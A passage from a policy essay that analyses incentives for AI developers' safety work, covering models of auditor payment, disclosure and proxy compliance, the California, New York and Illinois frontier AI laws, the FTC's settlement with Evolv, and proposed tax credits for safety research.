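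| How companies behave | Bounty, good auditor | Bounty, poor auditor | Vigilant, good auditor | Vigilant, poor auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Never safe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only under good auditing | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The incentive works in the bottom row, where companies behave under a good auditor but not under a poor one, so only the good auditor keeps its payment. The payment only has to exceed the extra cost of good auditing, which is 1 here. If poor auditors caught half of unsafe companies instead of none, the payment would have to exceed 1/(1 − 0.5²), or about 1.33.

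The top row shows why the vigilant incentive doesn't work perfectly. If every company is always safe, a poor auditor earns more than a good one, so auditors gradually become complacent and unsafe companies can return. In the middle row, neither scheme makes good auditing worthwhile at a payment of 1.2. The researchers consider this an advantage when the risk is low, because auditors then give up instead of slowing companies that society would prefer to move fast. They calculate that private auditors do better than a government regulator with the same detection rate, because the regulator would keep punishing companies whether or not the risk justified it.

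The value of auditing depends heavily on who suffers in a disaster. In the basic model, only the unsafe company suffers, and with an illustrative 50 percent risk and a fourfold speed advantage for large language models, auditing mainly causes unnecessary delay. If a disaster also harms everyone else, and that harm is about a fifth as large as society's benefit from having the technology early, auditing becomes clearly worthwhile and unnecessary delay matters much less.

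The vigilant incentive also requires the government to discover which unsafe companies an auditor missed, and the model assumes it always does. Accidents would reveal some of them. But a false disclosure about tests may cause no accident, so a regulator would need another source of evidence, such as a former employee or a repeat audit of a few companies chosen at random. The incentive's effect is also weaker with about ten AI companies, which is closer to the number that build the most advanced systems, than with 50.

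The case against bounties is stronger than the case for the vigilant incentive, because it depends only on companies noticing good auditors and responding. It probably applies to auditors of safety claims too, since auditors paid a bounty for each false page would earn nothing once companies stopped publishing false pages. Bounties may also encourage false fails because, as the researchers point out, an auditor that can't find real misconduct has a reason to exaggerate small faults. They make an exception for bug bounties, in which a company pays outsiders to report its flaws and nobody punishes it for what they find.

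### What an auditor needs to see

Paying auditors well achieves little if companies can decide what the auditors see. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes audits for companies whose systems are no more than a year behind the best available. Auditors would check the companies' safety claims and compare the companies' practices with company policies, the law and industry good practice. They would need secure access to confidential information from sources such as the inner workings of models, training processes, records of how the company divides its computing power, minutes of decisions and interviews with staff.

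The proposal describes four AI Assurance Levels, which tell readers how far they can trust an audit:

- AAL-1 matches the best current practice. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a baseline for all companies in this group.
- AAL-2 requires more confidential information, relies less on what the company says and examines the whole company. They recommend it as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
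- AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. At AAL-4, an auditor could rule out any deception by the company that was serious enough to matter.

Current audits can support fines for many narrow false claims, but they can't yet rule out that a determined company has hidden a dangerous system or falsified its records. A pass at AAL-1 or AAL-2 is therefore weak evidence about a company that is prepared to deceive the auditor. A funder that treated such a pass as proof would sometimes subsidize companies that were only pretending to invest in safety.

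An accurate audit can also go out of date within days, because companies change their models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to lapse when those conditions change. Under that rule, the chatbot company could not keep advertising an audit of last year's version.

Companies that pay for their own audits may look for a lenient auditor. The proposal would require auditors to disclose their financial ties, use standard contracts and wait before moving between auditing and industry. It also calls for a body to supervise the auditors, modelled on the US board that oversees auditors of listed companies. This is a sensible answer to the problem of poor auditors described in *Both eyes open*, because a supervisor that can recognise poor auditing could catch it before a disaster reveals it. But the supervisor would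 have to hire from the same small pool of experts as the auditors and the developers.

### Companies that find their own faults

A penalty for false claims can discourage a company from checking whether its claims are true. Suppose the chatbot company has published a safety result in good faith and thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a second check would show it to be wrong. The fine for an incorrect claim that an ordinary check would have exposed is $200,000. If the company checks again and reports any error, it expects to pay 30 percent of $200,000, or $60,000. If it doesn't check, and the regulator would find such an error only 10 percent of the time, it expects to pay 10 percent of that, or $6,000.

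A safe harbour, a rule that protects people from liability if they meet certain conditions, could remove this problem. If the fine for a self-reported error were $20,000, looking for errors would cost an expected $6,000, the same as not looking. At any lower fine, looking would be cheaper, apart from the cost of the second test. Reporting an error would also be cheaper than hiding it, which would carry a 10 percent chance of a $200,000 fine.

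The safe harbour that Brundage and colleagues recommend protects good-faith safety researchers and auditors, provided the auditors follow established good practice. This is useful because an outsider who fears a lawsuit may not report a fault. *AI as a Credence Good* (Zhang, Li and Bao, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, suggests reducing liability for companies that meet certain certification or audit requirements, which is closer to protection for developers.

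A safe harbour for developers would need narrow conditions. If it covered deliberate lies, a company could win contracts with an invented evaluation and then confess once it had been paid. Limiting the protection to honest errors that the company promptly reports and corrects would prevent this, as would requiring the company to offer refunds. The company would still have to compensate people harmed by the fault, because the safe harbour is meant only to make looking for faults less expensive.

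### Passing the test without reducing the harm

Even an honest audit achieves little if it measures the wrong thing. In *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) model a vendor that chooses how much auditability to provide (the documents and access that let outsiders check its system) and how much mitigation to do (the work that makes harm less likely). Customers buy only if auditability reaches a required minimum. The vendor meets the minimum exactly, because going further costs money and makes it easier for a regulator to gather evidence against it. If the vendor also does less mitigation than would be best for society, Burnat and Davidson call the result proxy compliance.

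In the model, the vendor's mitigation depends on its exposure to penalties. Some of that exposure comes from evidence in the vendor's own documents and evidence from customers that monitor the system. Customers monitor less when switching vendors is expensive, because evidence of a problem is less useful to a customer that can't easily leave. Independent audits add exposure that the vendor can't reduce by withholding documents.

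In the worked example, the chance of harm is 60 percent with no mitigation, and eliminating it would be best for society. The first two rows below come from Burnat and Davidson, and the others follow from the same equations.

| Setting | Mitigation | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Switching is hard, no independent audits | 0.23 | 37% |
| Switching is easier, no independent audits | 0.33 | 27% |
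| Switching is hard, required auditability doubled | 0.35 | 25% |
| Switching is hard, some independent audits (0.2 on the model's scale) | 0.41 | 19% |
| Switching is hard, stronger independent audits (0.42) | 0.60 | 0% |

Audits are most effective here, but more documentation also helps a good deal, because a regulator can use the documents as evidence. The documents are valuable only if there is a penalty. Without one, the vendor would do no mitigation, however much auditability customers required.

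The model doesn't include subsidies, but its logic suggests that if a funder paid for documentation alone, the vendor would take the money, write the documents and leave the product unchanged. The same would apply to any other proxy, such as the number of test conversations or a benchmark score. A funder can reduce the problem by paying for several kinds of evidence that are hard to improve without improving the product, and by having someone other than the vendor collect it.

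Burnat and Davidson suggest two further remedies. Compulsory incident reporting would give the regulator evidence that doesn't come from the vendor's documents. Liability that depends directly on harm would work even when nobody could verify the vendor's safety work. It avoids most of the difficulties of testing, but it fails with developers that can't pay for the harm. The model has a single vendor, leaves out reputation and uses illustrative numbers, so its ranking of the remedies is only suggestive. Burnat and Davidson also warn that auditing can become a proxy if auditors and companies both benefit from merely looking rigorous.

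Keeping a test secret stops a company from training on its questions, but the company may still learn from its scores what the test rewards. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) simulated this in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, with six AI providers, 13 benchmarks and 51 groups of customers. Compared with what customers needed, the benchmarks gave too much weight to reasoning and coding, and too little to safety in the later rounds. Providers couldn't see these weights exactly, but they learned them by comparing their scores with what they had expected.

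Private tests brought scores closer to customer satisfaction on most benchmarks but further from it on a few. This is plausible, because a test that is kept secret to stop a company from memorising answers may still measure the wrong thing. Dave and colleagues present the simulation as a source of hypotheses, and part of the gap follows directly from the weights they chose.

### Why silence should be bad news

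A company can avoid a claim penalty by publishing nothing, but in theory buyers can prevent this on their own. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom set out the argument in 1981, and economists call the result unravelling.

Suppose five companies sell chatbots worth $100,000, $80,000, $60,000, $40,000 and $20,000 to a hospital, depending on how safe they are. Each company knows what its own chatbot is worth and can publish proof for free, but it can't publish a false result. If nobody publishes, the hospital pays each company the average, $60,000. The two best companies publish because they can get more than that. The other three chatbots are worth $40,000 on average, which gives the $60,000 company a reason to publish. The average for the last two is $30,000, so the $40,000 company publishes as well. Only the worst company gains nothing by publishing, and the hospital can infer from its silence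 that its chatbot is worth $20,000.

If buyers were in practice suspicious of companies that published no safety results, a penalty for false claims would be much more powerful than it is in the small model. The penalty would make published results believable, and suspicion would hurt companies that published nothing, so a careless company could not benefit from lying about its results or withholding them. But this argument requires disclosure to be cheap, truthful and easy to understand, and disclosure of AI safety results often isn't.

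The cost of proof alone can stop the process. Suppose proof requires an audit that costs each company $28,000. The best company publishes, and then the $80,000 company does too. The next company stays silent because it would keep only $32,000 after paying for an audit, less than the $40,000 it gets without publishing.

| Situation | Companies that publish | Price for a silent company |
|---|---|---|
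| Proof is free | All except the worst | $20,000 |
| Proof costs $28,000 | The best two | $40,000 |
| Proof costs $28,000, and the best company can't afford it | None | $60,000 |

The last row shows how one company's shortage of cash can stop every company from disclosing. When the best company can't afford an audit, the hospital has reason to think well of silent companies. The $80,000 company would keep only $52,000 if it published, so it stays silent too. A $28,000 grant to the best company would lead both to publish, though the funder would pay for only one audit. Careless companies benefit most when careful companies are too poor to publish, because the hospital can't tell the two apart.

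Unravelling also fails when nobody checks companies' claims. If companies can invent results, the worst company will publish the same results as the best, and the hospital will learn nothing from either. A company may also falsely claim to have no results, as in the model by de Bettignies and colleagues. Buyers can't easily dismiss that claim while many small AI developers probably have none.

### When more disclosure does not help

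In the five-company example, publishing creates no value. The hospital pays $300,000 in total in every row of the table, so the audits only move money from the worse companies to the better ones. Disclosure is worth its cost only if it changes what companies do or which products people use.

*Climate conscious investors, carbon disclosures, and efficiency* (Agarwal and Suarez, 2024) shows that the changes can go in the wrong direction. In the paper's model, firms differ in how much carbon they emit per unit of investment, and they can pay to disclose this. Investors who care about the climate charge dirtier firms more for funding. The cleanest firms disclose, and investors charge the rest a rate based on the average for that group.

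Subsidising disclosure leads more firms to reveal their emissions. The firms that stay silent then look dirtier, so they pay more for capital, invest less and emit less. But the newly disclosing firms pay less for capital, invest more and emit more. Total emissions can rise or fall, and Agarwal and Suarez give examples of both. If investors already take full account of the damage from emissions, or taxes fully cover it, firms always disclose too much and the best policy would tax disclosure. This is because each firm ignores that part of its gain from disclosing comes from making silent firms look worse.

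An AI developer that publishes a fairly good safety result might raise money more cheaply and sell its chatbot to far more people. If the chatbot were still somewhat dangerous, total harm could increase. A funder could avoid this by requiring a minimum level of safety as well as publication.

The best reason for encouraging disclosure is that it gives firms an incentive to make small improvements, which Agarwal and Suarez acknowledge the model leaves out. A silent firm has little such incentive, because investors can't see the improvement and go on charging the average. In the table's second row, the worst company could double the value of its chatbot to $40,000 and receive far less than the full benefit. This incentive matters more for AI safety than moving money between companies, since the aim is to increase safety work. Disclosure should therefore cover improvements as well as final results,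 so that a company near the bottom has something to gain.

### When buyers cannot interpret the results

Even truthful disclosure fails if buyers don't understand it. In *The Economics of Credence Goods*, Dulleck distinguishes goods by when buyers learn their quality. Buyers can judge clothes by inspecting them before purchase and wine by drinking it, but they may never learn the quality of a credence good, such as a car repair. AI safety is partly a credence good because a hospital may not notice a chatbot's dangerous reply, or know whether a different chatbot would have done better.

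Zhang and colleagues model two AI companies that can each sell a cheap version or a more reliable one. A company with a reliable version can pay for truthful certification, but only some buyers understand it. The others ignore reliability and choose by price and speed.

Suppose there are a million users, and each company earns $500,000 if both sell the cheap version. The reliable version costs $300,000 to develop and $0.30 more per user to run. It saves each user $2 in errors but is slower, which costs the user $0.20. Only 20 percent of buyers would understand a certificate at first. Under the model's formulas, with these invented numbers, a company that developed the reliable version would do best to spend about $66,000 on certification, which would raise the share of buyers who understand to 38 percent. Its profit would then be only $226,000, so neither company develops the reliable version,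 even though society would be about $448,000 better off if one of them did. Zhang and colleagues call this a quality trap.

Any one of three policies would make the reliable version as profitable as the cheap one:

- a subsidy of about $274,000 for the company that develops it;
- liability that adds about $0.68 per user to the cost of the cheap version;
- public testing and explanation that raise the initial share of buyers who understand certification from 20 to 54 percent.

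Liability's main advantage over certification is that it doesn't depend on what buyers understand. But it doesn't provide the $366,000 that a company has to spend on development and certification before it sells anything. For a developer with limited resources, only a subsidy paid in advance would do that. Public testing could also help a small company, which would no longer have to persuade buyers on its own that its results mattered.

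The model assumes that certificates are always true, so no company can benefit from pretending. Zhang and colleagues point out that it also does not let buyers treat silence as bad news. It is therefore best seen as an argument that disclosure can fail even when nobody lies, a problem that a penalty for false claims would not fix. A hospital network that pooled its experts to interpret safety results might do more good than a higher fine.

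### Who pays for the audit

An audit usually has a large fixed cost, because the auditor has to learn how the product works whether it has 100 users or 100 million. A $30,000 audit takes 10 percent of the revenue of a company that earns $300,000 a year, but 0.01 percent of the revenue of one that earns $300 million. The same audit requirement can therefore push the small company out of the market even if its product is just as safe.

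In the small model, a $20,000 audit fee would stop Firm B by turning its $10,000 profit from safety work into a $10,000 loss, so it would prefer to stay silent. A funder would have to advance it $60,000 instead of $40,000. Firm A would still make a profit and continue. Expensive verification can therefore drive away the developers that a conditional subsidy is most meant to help, unless the funder also pays for the verification.

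Asking developers to pay for their own audits burdens them and creates a conflict of interest. *Both eyes open* observes that companies would probably pay more for auditors they expect to be lenient, and Brundage and colleagues call the search for other payment models urgent. A public body could instead choose the auditors and fund them through a levy on all developers in proportion to revenue. If 100 developers had combined revenue of $3 billion and each needed a $30,000 audit, a levy of 0.1 percent would cover the total. A company with $300,000 in revenue would pay $300. Large developers would object that they were subsidising competitors, but they would also benefit if buyers could trust the industry's claims.

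Governments could also ask for less from small companies. The proposal by Brundage and colleagues covers only companies near the frontier, so it would not apply to a small company that adapts somebody else's model. That company could rely on the provider's audit for the underlying model and pay only for a check of its own changes. But a hospital might mistakenly treat the provider's audit as covering the whole product. The chatbot company's instructions could make the model respond badly to suicidal users even if the underlying model had passed every test.

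The two instruments also need different numbers of audits. A funder has to check every company it pays, so 100 grants would require 100 audits, which would cost $3 million at $30,000 each. A regulator can check 10 of 100 claims for $300,000 and rely on large fines to deter false claims. Those fines work only on companies that can pay them, whereas a funder can withhold unpaid grant money from a company however little it owns. It therefore makes sense to spot-check the claims of wealthy developers and spend most of the audit budget on poorer ones that receive grants.

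## Laws and programmes that pay or punish AI developers

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that allow fines against the largest AI developers for misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Illinois will also require these developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Legislators exempted small developers from most of these rules, and there is little public money to help small developers test their own products.

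### Bans on misleading statements

California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. Its text appears in AGORA, a database of AI laws, as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The law applies to "frontier developers", which have trained or started to train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They may not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. The ban does not apply to statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances.

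This exception is close to the test of fault that a claim penalty needs. A developer that sincerely believed a false statement could still be liable if it skipped an obvious check, because its belief would not be reasonable. If the law applied to the chatbot company, the exception would probably protect it when a software fault had duplicated its test conversations, but not if it left the wrong number up after someone pointed out the fault.

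The law does not apply to the chatbot company, though, because the company has not trained a frontier model and its false page is not about catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must give expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade control. A chatbot that gives dangerous advice to one user at a time doesn't meet this definition, however many users it harms.

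California's SB 53 bans all frontier developers from making misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it sets a fine only for "large" ones, which together with their affiliated companies had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. Smaller frontier developers that break the ban face no fine under SB 53, though other laws may still apply.

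New York and Illinois copied most of this. New York's RAISE Act, as amended by the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois enacted SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the text of that law, has the same ban, good-faith exception and revenue threshold as the other two laws.

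| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest fine for a misleading statement | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Usual deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year from 2028 |
| Charge on large developers to pay for oversight | No | Yes | Yes |

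A company can usually avoid a penalty for false claims by saying nothing. The three laws partly prevent this by requiring large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. A large developer that publishes nothing can face the same fine as one that publishes something false.

Smaller frontier developers have to publish much less than larger ones. They must report details such as a model's release date, languages and intended uses, but not whether they tested it for safety. An analysis for the California State Assembly calls this a less stringent report.

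Even large developers can stay silent outside the documents they have to publish. A comment on the LessWrong summary *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* argues that the ban gives companies a reason not to discuss catastrophic risk in interviews and posts. This is plausible, given how quickly Canadian oil companies deleted their environmental claims. But the good-faith exception should make honest speech safer than it was under the Canadian rules. A developer's lawyers may still advise silence, since a court would decide what was "reasonable" only after the company had spoken.

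### How much the fines deter

California can fine a company under SB 53 only if its yearly revenue is more than $500 million, so a $1 million fine is less than 0.2 percent of that revenue. A company with yearly revenue of $10 billion takes in $1 million in less than an hour.

The small model can help estimate the effect of a fine this size. Suppose a real safety programme costs $5 million, faking the results costs $100,000, and the Attorney General would detect the faking 25 percent of the time. The expected penalty is $250,000, which brings the expected cost of faking to $350,000. The real programme would still cost $4.65 million more. At this detection rate, the fine can change the company's decision only if the real programme costs at most $250,000 more than faking the results would cost before any penalty.

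California and New York both started with larger fines. Changes to SB 53 cut California's maximum from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. New York's original law allowed $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. In the example, pretending would still have been $2.4 million cheaper with a $10 million fine.

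The total could be higher if a court counted each false statement separately. Ten violations could bring fines of up to $10 million in California and, if nine counted as later violations, $28 million in New York or Illinois. An official finding that a company lied about catastrophic risk might also drive away customers, staff and investors. Those losses would probably deter a company with billions in revenue more than the fine would.

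The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, ties its largest fines to revenue. A provider of general-purpose AI models that breaks the rules can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with revenue of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. This is mainly a conduct penalty, but it also applies to a provider that gives the European Commission misleading information in reply to a request. The rule on misleading information does not cover lies told only to customers.

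### The case against Evolv

Older laws against deceiving customers apply to companies of any size and cover safety claims unrelated to catastrophe. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer-protection agency, can sue companies for deceptive advertising. In autumn 2024 it announced five cases over deceptive AI claims or uses of AI, then brought another against Evolv Technologies, which sells AI-powered scanners that screen people for weapons.

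Schools made up half of Evolv's business. According to the FTC, the company falsely claimed that its scanners would detect all weapons, ignore harmless items and cut labour costs by 70 percent compared with metal detectors. In October 2022, a scanner reportedly missed a seven-inch knife that was later used to stab a student. School officials then made the system more sensitive, and the false alarm rate reached 50 percent. Evolv settled without admitting or denying the allegations.

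A court approved the settlement in December 2024. The FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) sets out its terms. Evolv may not make claims about how well any of its products work, or about test results, unless it already has competent and reliable evidence that the claims are true. Qualified people must have produced that evidence objectively, using methods their profession generally accepts as accurate.

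This rule makes false safety claims much easier to punish. The FTC can ask Evolv what evidence it had when it published the claim, instead of running its own tests to prove that a scanner misses knives. Under a similar rule, a regulator could catch the chatbot company's false page by asking for the test conversations. The rule would work less well for claims that an AI system is "aligned" or will not escape control, since experts have not agreed on a test for either.

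The settlement included no fine, but it required Evolv to let certain schools cancel their contracts within 60 days of receiving a notice. The offer covered schools that had signed contracts between April 2022 and June 2023. It excluded any school that had tried the scanners for at least 30 days before signing, bought 15 or more, or added more after using the first ones for over 45 days. These schools had presumably had a better chance to judge the scanners. The offer did not cover stadiums and hospitals, which also used the scanners.

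Losing customers deters a company only if they leave soon enough. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a school agreed to pay Evolv $100,000 a year for four years and cancelled after two and a half. Evolv would lose $150,000. It would keep the $250,000 already paid, because the settlement did not require it to refund earlier payments. A company that expected this might still find the false claim worth making.

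For ten years, Evolv must also record its advertisements and customer complaints, and keep each record for five years. The order lets the FTC pose as a customer to check what Evolv's staff tell buyers. These powers make a second false claim much riskier than the first. But Evolv can comply by dropping the claims it cannot support, without building a better scanner.

### Rules that developers write for themselves

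The three state laws also penalise conduct. Each large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, and can be fined for failing to follow it. The framework must cover ten topics, including protection against theft of model weights, the use of outside evaluators and the risks from models the company uses only internally. The laws do not set the level of risk at which a developer must stop.

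Fining developers for breaking their safety commitments makes some voluntary commitments enforceable, but it also gives developers a reason to commit to less. A developer that promises to pause training when a model reaches a certain capability could be fined for continuing, while it would be very hard to show that a competitor had broken a promise only to "consider appropriate measures".

Developers can also change their frameworks, but they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days of a material change. These rules would allow Anthropic's decision to drop its pledge to pause if it gave its reasons on time. A large developer that is about to break its framework can therefore avoid some of the legal risk by rewriting it first.

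Regulators will need evidence from inside the company to enforce these rules. SB 53 therefore protects employees who work on serious safety risks if they report violations, including misleading statements, to the authorities. Large developers must also let these employees report concerns anonymously within the company. At almost no cost to the state, an employee who knows that a test never took place can expose a claim that it did, so protecting employees may uncover more violations than a small team of inspectors could.

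### Audits that someone has to buy

From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor must have access to everything it reasonably needs, including the unredacted versions of published documents. Its report must describe any significant failures to comply, the company's internal controls and the information the auditor examined. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

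The audit covers the whole section of the law that bans misleading statements, so auditors should check what developers say about catastrophic risk as well as whether they have followed their frameworks. This could make detection much more likely. But if the chance of catching a first lie rose from 25 to 80 percent, the expected fine would rise only from $250,000 to $800,000, which is small for a company of this size. The published report probably matters more, because customers and investors can read it.

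The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Illinois bars either from having a financial interest in the other and bars the developer from making any payment depend on the result. These rules prevent the most obvious corruption, but a developer that dislikes a critical report can hire a different auditor the following year. The law does not create a body to inspect the auditors' work.

California will vet some AI auditors. Under SB 813, which the governor signed on 9 September 2026, a state agency has until the start of 2028 to develop criteria for designating "independent verification organizations" qualified to assess AI systems. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the agency must also develop procedures for suspending or removing an organisation, for example for misrepresentations in its audit reports or conflicts of interest. SB 813 does not require any developer to hire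 one of these organisations. CIO Dive reported that a second law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence and transparency. Illinois, by contrast, will require audits but will not vet the auditors.

SB 813 covers AI systems of any size, so the chatbot company could hire one of these organisations to audit its chatbot. A hospital would have more reason to trust the audit than a page written by the company. If someone later sued over harm from the chatbot, a court could consider the audit, but it would not settle the case. This protection is much weaker than a safe harbour, and the law offers no money to a company that can't afford the fee.

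OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois law, according to the Daily Herald. Their support fits Jensen's suggestion that developers may welcome penalties that also bind their competitors, but it is weak evidence because the fines are small, both companies already published safety frameworks, and a company may support a mild law hoping to avoid a stricter one.

### Small developers and the revenue threshold

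The three state laws exempt most developers with limited resources. In SB 53, California's legislators said they wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but added that these companies might in future pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation.

Few small companies would reach even the computing threshold. If a chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, training a model with 10²⁶ operations would take about 69 million chip-hours and cost roughly $140 million. A company of a dozen people that adapts another company's model will spend far less.

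The revenue threshold is a poor measure of whether a frontier developer can pay for safety work. A new laboratory that has raised $2 billion but sold nothing is exempt from the fines, although it could easily afford an audit, while a company with $600 million in revenue and larger costs can be fined even if it is running out of cash. SB 53 requires a state department to recommend updates to the definition every year so that it applies to "well-resourced" developers. Adding a test based on money raised or spent on training would improve the definition.

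There is a good case for exempting small developers from audits and long reports, but a much weaker one for exempting them from fines for lying. In the small model, Firm A can afford safety work and does it when the fine is $200,000. Without a fine, it would earn $90,000 by pretending to do the work and only $60,000 by doing it, so it would pretend. An exemption meant to protect struggling companies would therefore remove Firm A's reason to be honest. Since the state bans already apply to smaller frontier developers, legislators could extend the fine to them without adding paperwork.

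The EU's AI Act lowers the maximum for many fines on small and medium-sized companies, including start-ups. The maximum for a larger company is the higher of a fixed amount and a percentage of revenue, while a smaller company's is the lower of the two. For breaches with a limit of €15 million or 3 percent of revenue, a start-up with revenue of €300,000 could pay at most €9,000. The start-up could probably afford that, but the fine would give it little reason to spend €90,000 on real tests instead of €10,000 on pretending to test. Bankruptcy would already limit what a regulator could collect from such a company, and the lower maximum limits it further.

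The Act's help with costs is more promising. Small companies can generally use its "regulatory sandboxes" free of charge to test systems under a regulator's supervision. Fees for some required safety assessments must also take a company's size into account. Both measures lower the cost of verification, though companies still have to pay their own staff and fix whatever problems the tests find.

### Who receives public money

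In July 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute announced the Alignment Project, a fund of about £15 million for research on keeping advanced AI systems under control. Researchers could apply for grants of up to £1 million, and Amazon Web Services offered computing credits. The fund supports research that could help many developers, rather than tests of any one company's product. Anthropic was among the backers, so a large developer is helping to pay outside researchers instead of receiving a government subsidy.

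Research grants like these avoid some of the problems of paying developers directly. An outside researcher has no product to speed up, so the grant is less likely to intensify a race. But the researcher can't decide whether a company delays a release, and may not have access to the model that most needs testing. If a funded team invents a better way to detect dangerous replies, a chatbot company still has to pay to implement it.

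SB 53 also includes a plan for a public computing cluster called CalCompute, but this part of the law takes effect only if the state provides money for it. If it does, a group of academics, workers' representatives and other experts must recommend by 1 January 2027 how the state should build and pay for the cluster and which users it should support. The plan's aims include safe AI and wider access to computing power, but the law does not require users to use any of that power for safety. If developers could use it as they liked, CalCompute would be the kind of general computing discount that does little for safety in the model by Jensen and colleagues, and sometimes makes it worse.

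Public computing power has the advantage that a developer receives it before doing the work. CalCompute could set aside some of its capacity for safety evaluations by small companies and keep records of which tests they ran. This would help companies that are short of cash and make it harder to fake testing, though they would still need people to judge the models' replies.

### Two proposals to pay developers

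In *AI Security Tax Incentive*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes a 25 percent tax credit for research on AI safety and security. To qualify, a company would have to spend more than it did the year before, publish its findings where safe and keep a public policy on how it manages risk. The credit would end after ten years unless the government renewed it.

The rule about extra spending is meant to avoid paying for work that companies would have done anyway, but the proposal doesn't make clear whether the credit covers only the increase over last year's spending or all spending once a company passes last year's total. If it covers all spending, a company that raised its spending from $10 million to $10.1 million would receive about $2.5 million for $100,000 of extra work.

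If the credit covered only the increase in safety spending, it would cost far less but give companies much less reason to spend more. Suppose a company with growing safety spending adds an extra $1 million for one year. It receives an extra $250,000, but its higher baseline reduces the next year's credit by the same amount. The company gains only the use of $250,000 for a year, which is worth about $12,000 at 5 percent interest. A permanent increase of $1 million a year would bring in $250,000 once, or 2.5 percent of what the company would spend over ten years. A fixed baseline, such as average spending over the three years before the law passed, would give companies a much stronger incentive.

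ARI's list of qualifying research is also broad. It includes data privacy and "human-AI collaboration", which a company might study to make its product more popular. Requiring companies to publish their findings would help, because outsiders could check that the research exists and use it. Requiring them to publish a policy would help less, since a company can describe safeguards it never applies. A small company without profits would gain nothing from the credit unless the government paid it out in cash, which ARI does not propose.

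Yonathan Arbel, a law professor at the University of Alabama, proposes a wider set of rewards in AI Frontiers. He suggests a tax credit for safety research and another, perhaps worth 10 percent of the price, for customers who buy AI services that have passed a strict safety certification. Certified companies could also get priority for government contracts. Because the customer credit would apply to foreign products too, it could influence developers that American regulators can't easily reach.

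The customer credit is a type of conditional subsidy, but most of its benefit would go to large companies. For the chatbot company, with sales of $300,000 a year, it would be worth at most $30,000, about the price of the audit in the earlier example. For a provider with $10 billion in eligible sales, it would be worth $1 billion, even if the provider would have met the standard anyway. A cap on the total that each company's customers could claim would save most of this money.

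Arbel accepts that companies might relabel ordinary development as safety research, but he thinks elaborate schemes would be irrational because the subsidy would be modest and exposure would damage a company's reputation. The Chinese companies that relabelled office costs as research are a good reason to doubt this, because relabelling can be as simple as moving a cost to a different line of the accounts.

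He also recommends prizes, such as a presidential medal for safety research, because companies can't easily fake the achievement. He cites a US workplace-safety programme as evidence that recognition works, since its members have injury rates about 50 percent below the average for their industries. But safer workplaces are more likely to qualify for such a programme, so we can't tell from the figure how much the recognition improved safety. A public ranking of AI developers would have another weakness, because some safety benchmarks mostly reward general capability.

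### Whether the public should pay rich companies

A common-sense objection to these subsidies is that making a product safe is part of the cost of selling it. Governments do not usually pay restaurants to keep their kitchens clean, for example. The objection is especially strong when the company has billions of dollars in revenue and chose to build the system that creates the danger.

Arbel argues that a subsidy can change how a rich company spends its next dollar even if the company doesn't need the money. He compares such a subsidy to the tax credit for rare-disease research that the US introduced in 1983. Drug companies could already afford this research but had little reason to do it. Regulators approved hundreds of new drugs for rare diseases in the following decades.

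Subsidies for rare-disease drugs are a good answer to the claim that subsidies can't affect rich companies, but they don't address whether it is fair to make taxpayers pay. Drug companies did not cause the rare diseases, whereas AI developers create the risks that the subsidy would pay them to reduce. A fine or a required test could also change how a rich company spends its next dollar, and the company would pay for it. In Tsoy's model, fines and subsidies of equal strength produce the same amount of safety when firms can pay the fines, so effectiveness alone is not a reason to choose the subsidy.

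Arbel also argues that American legislators are more likely to approve rewards than penalties. He may be right about the federal government, but three months after his article appeared, Illinois enacted its audit law, which passed one chamber unanimously and the other with only five votes against. Still, the low fines in all three states suggest he is partly right. California's legislators cut the maximum fine by 90 percent before they passed SB 53, and New York's made the same cut after their law was signed but before it took effect.

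The fairness objection is weaker when the benefit goes well beyond the company's own customers. A developer has a duty to test its own chatbot, but it is harder to argue that it must also invent a better test and give it to its competitors. Paying for published research of this kind, whether at a university or at the developer, is therefore easier to defend than paying for a company's routine evaluations.

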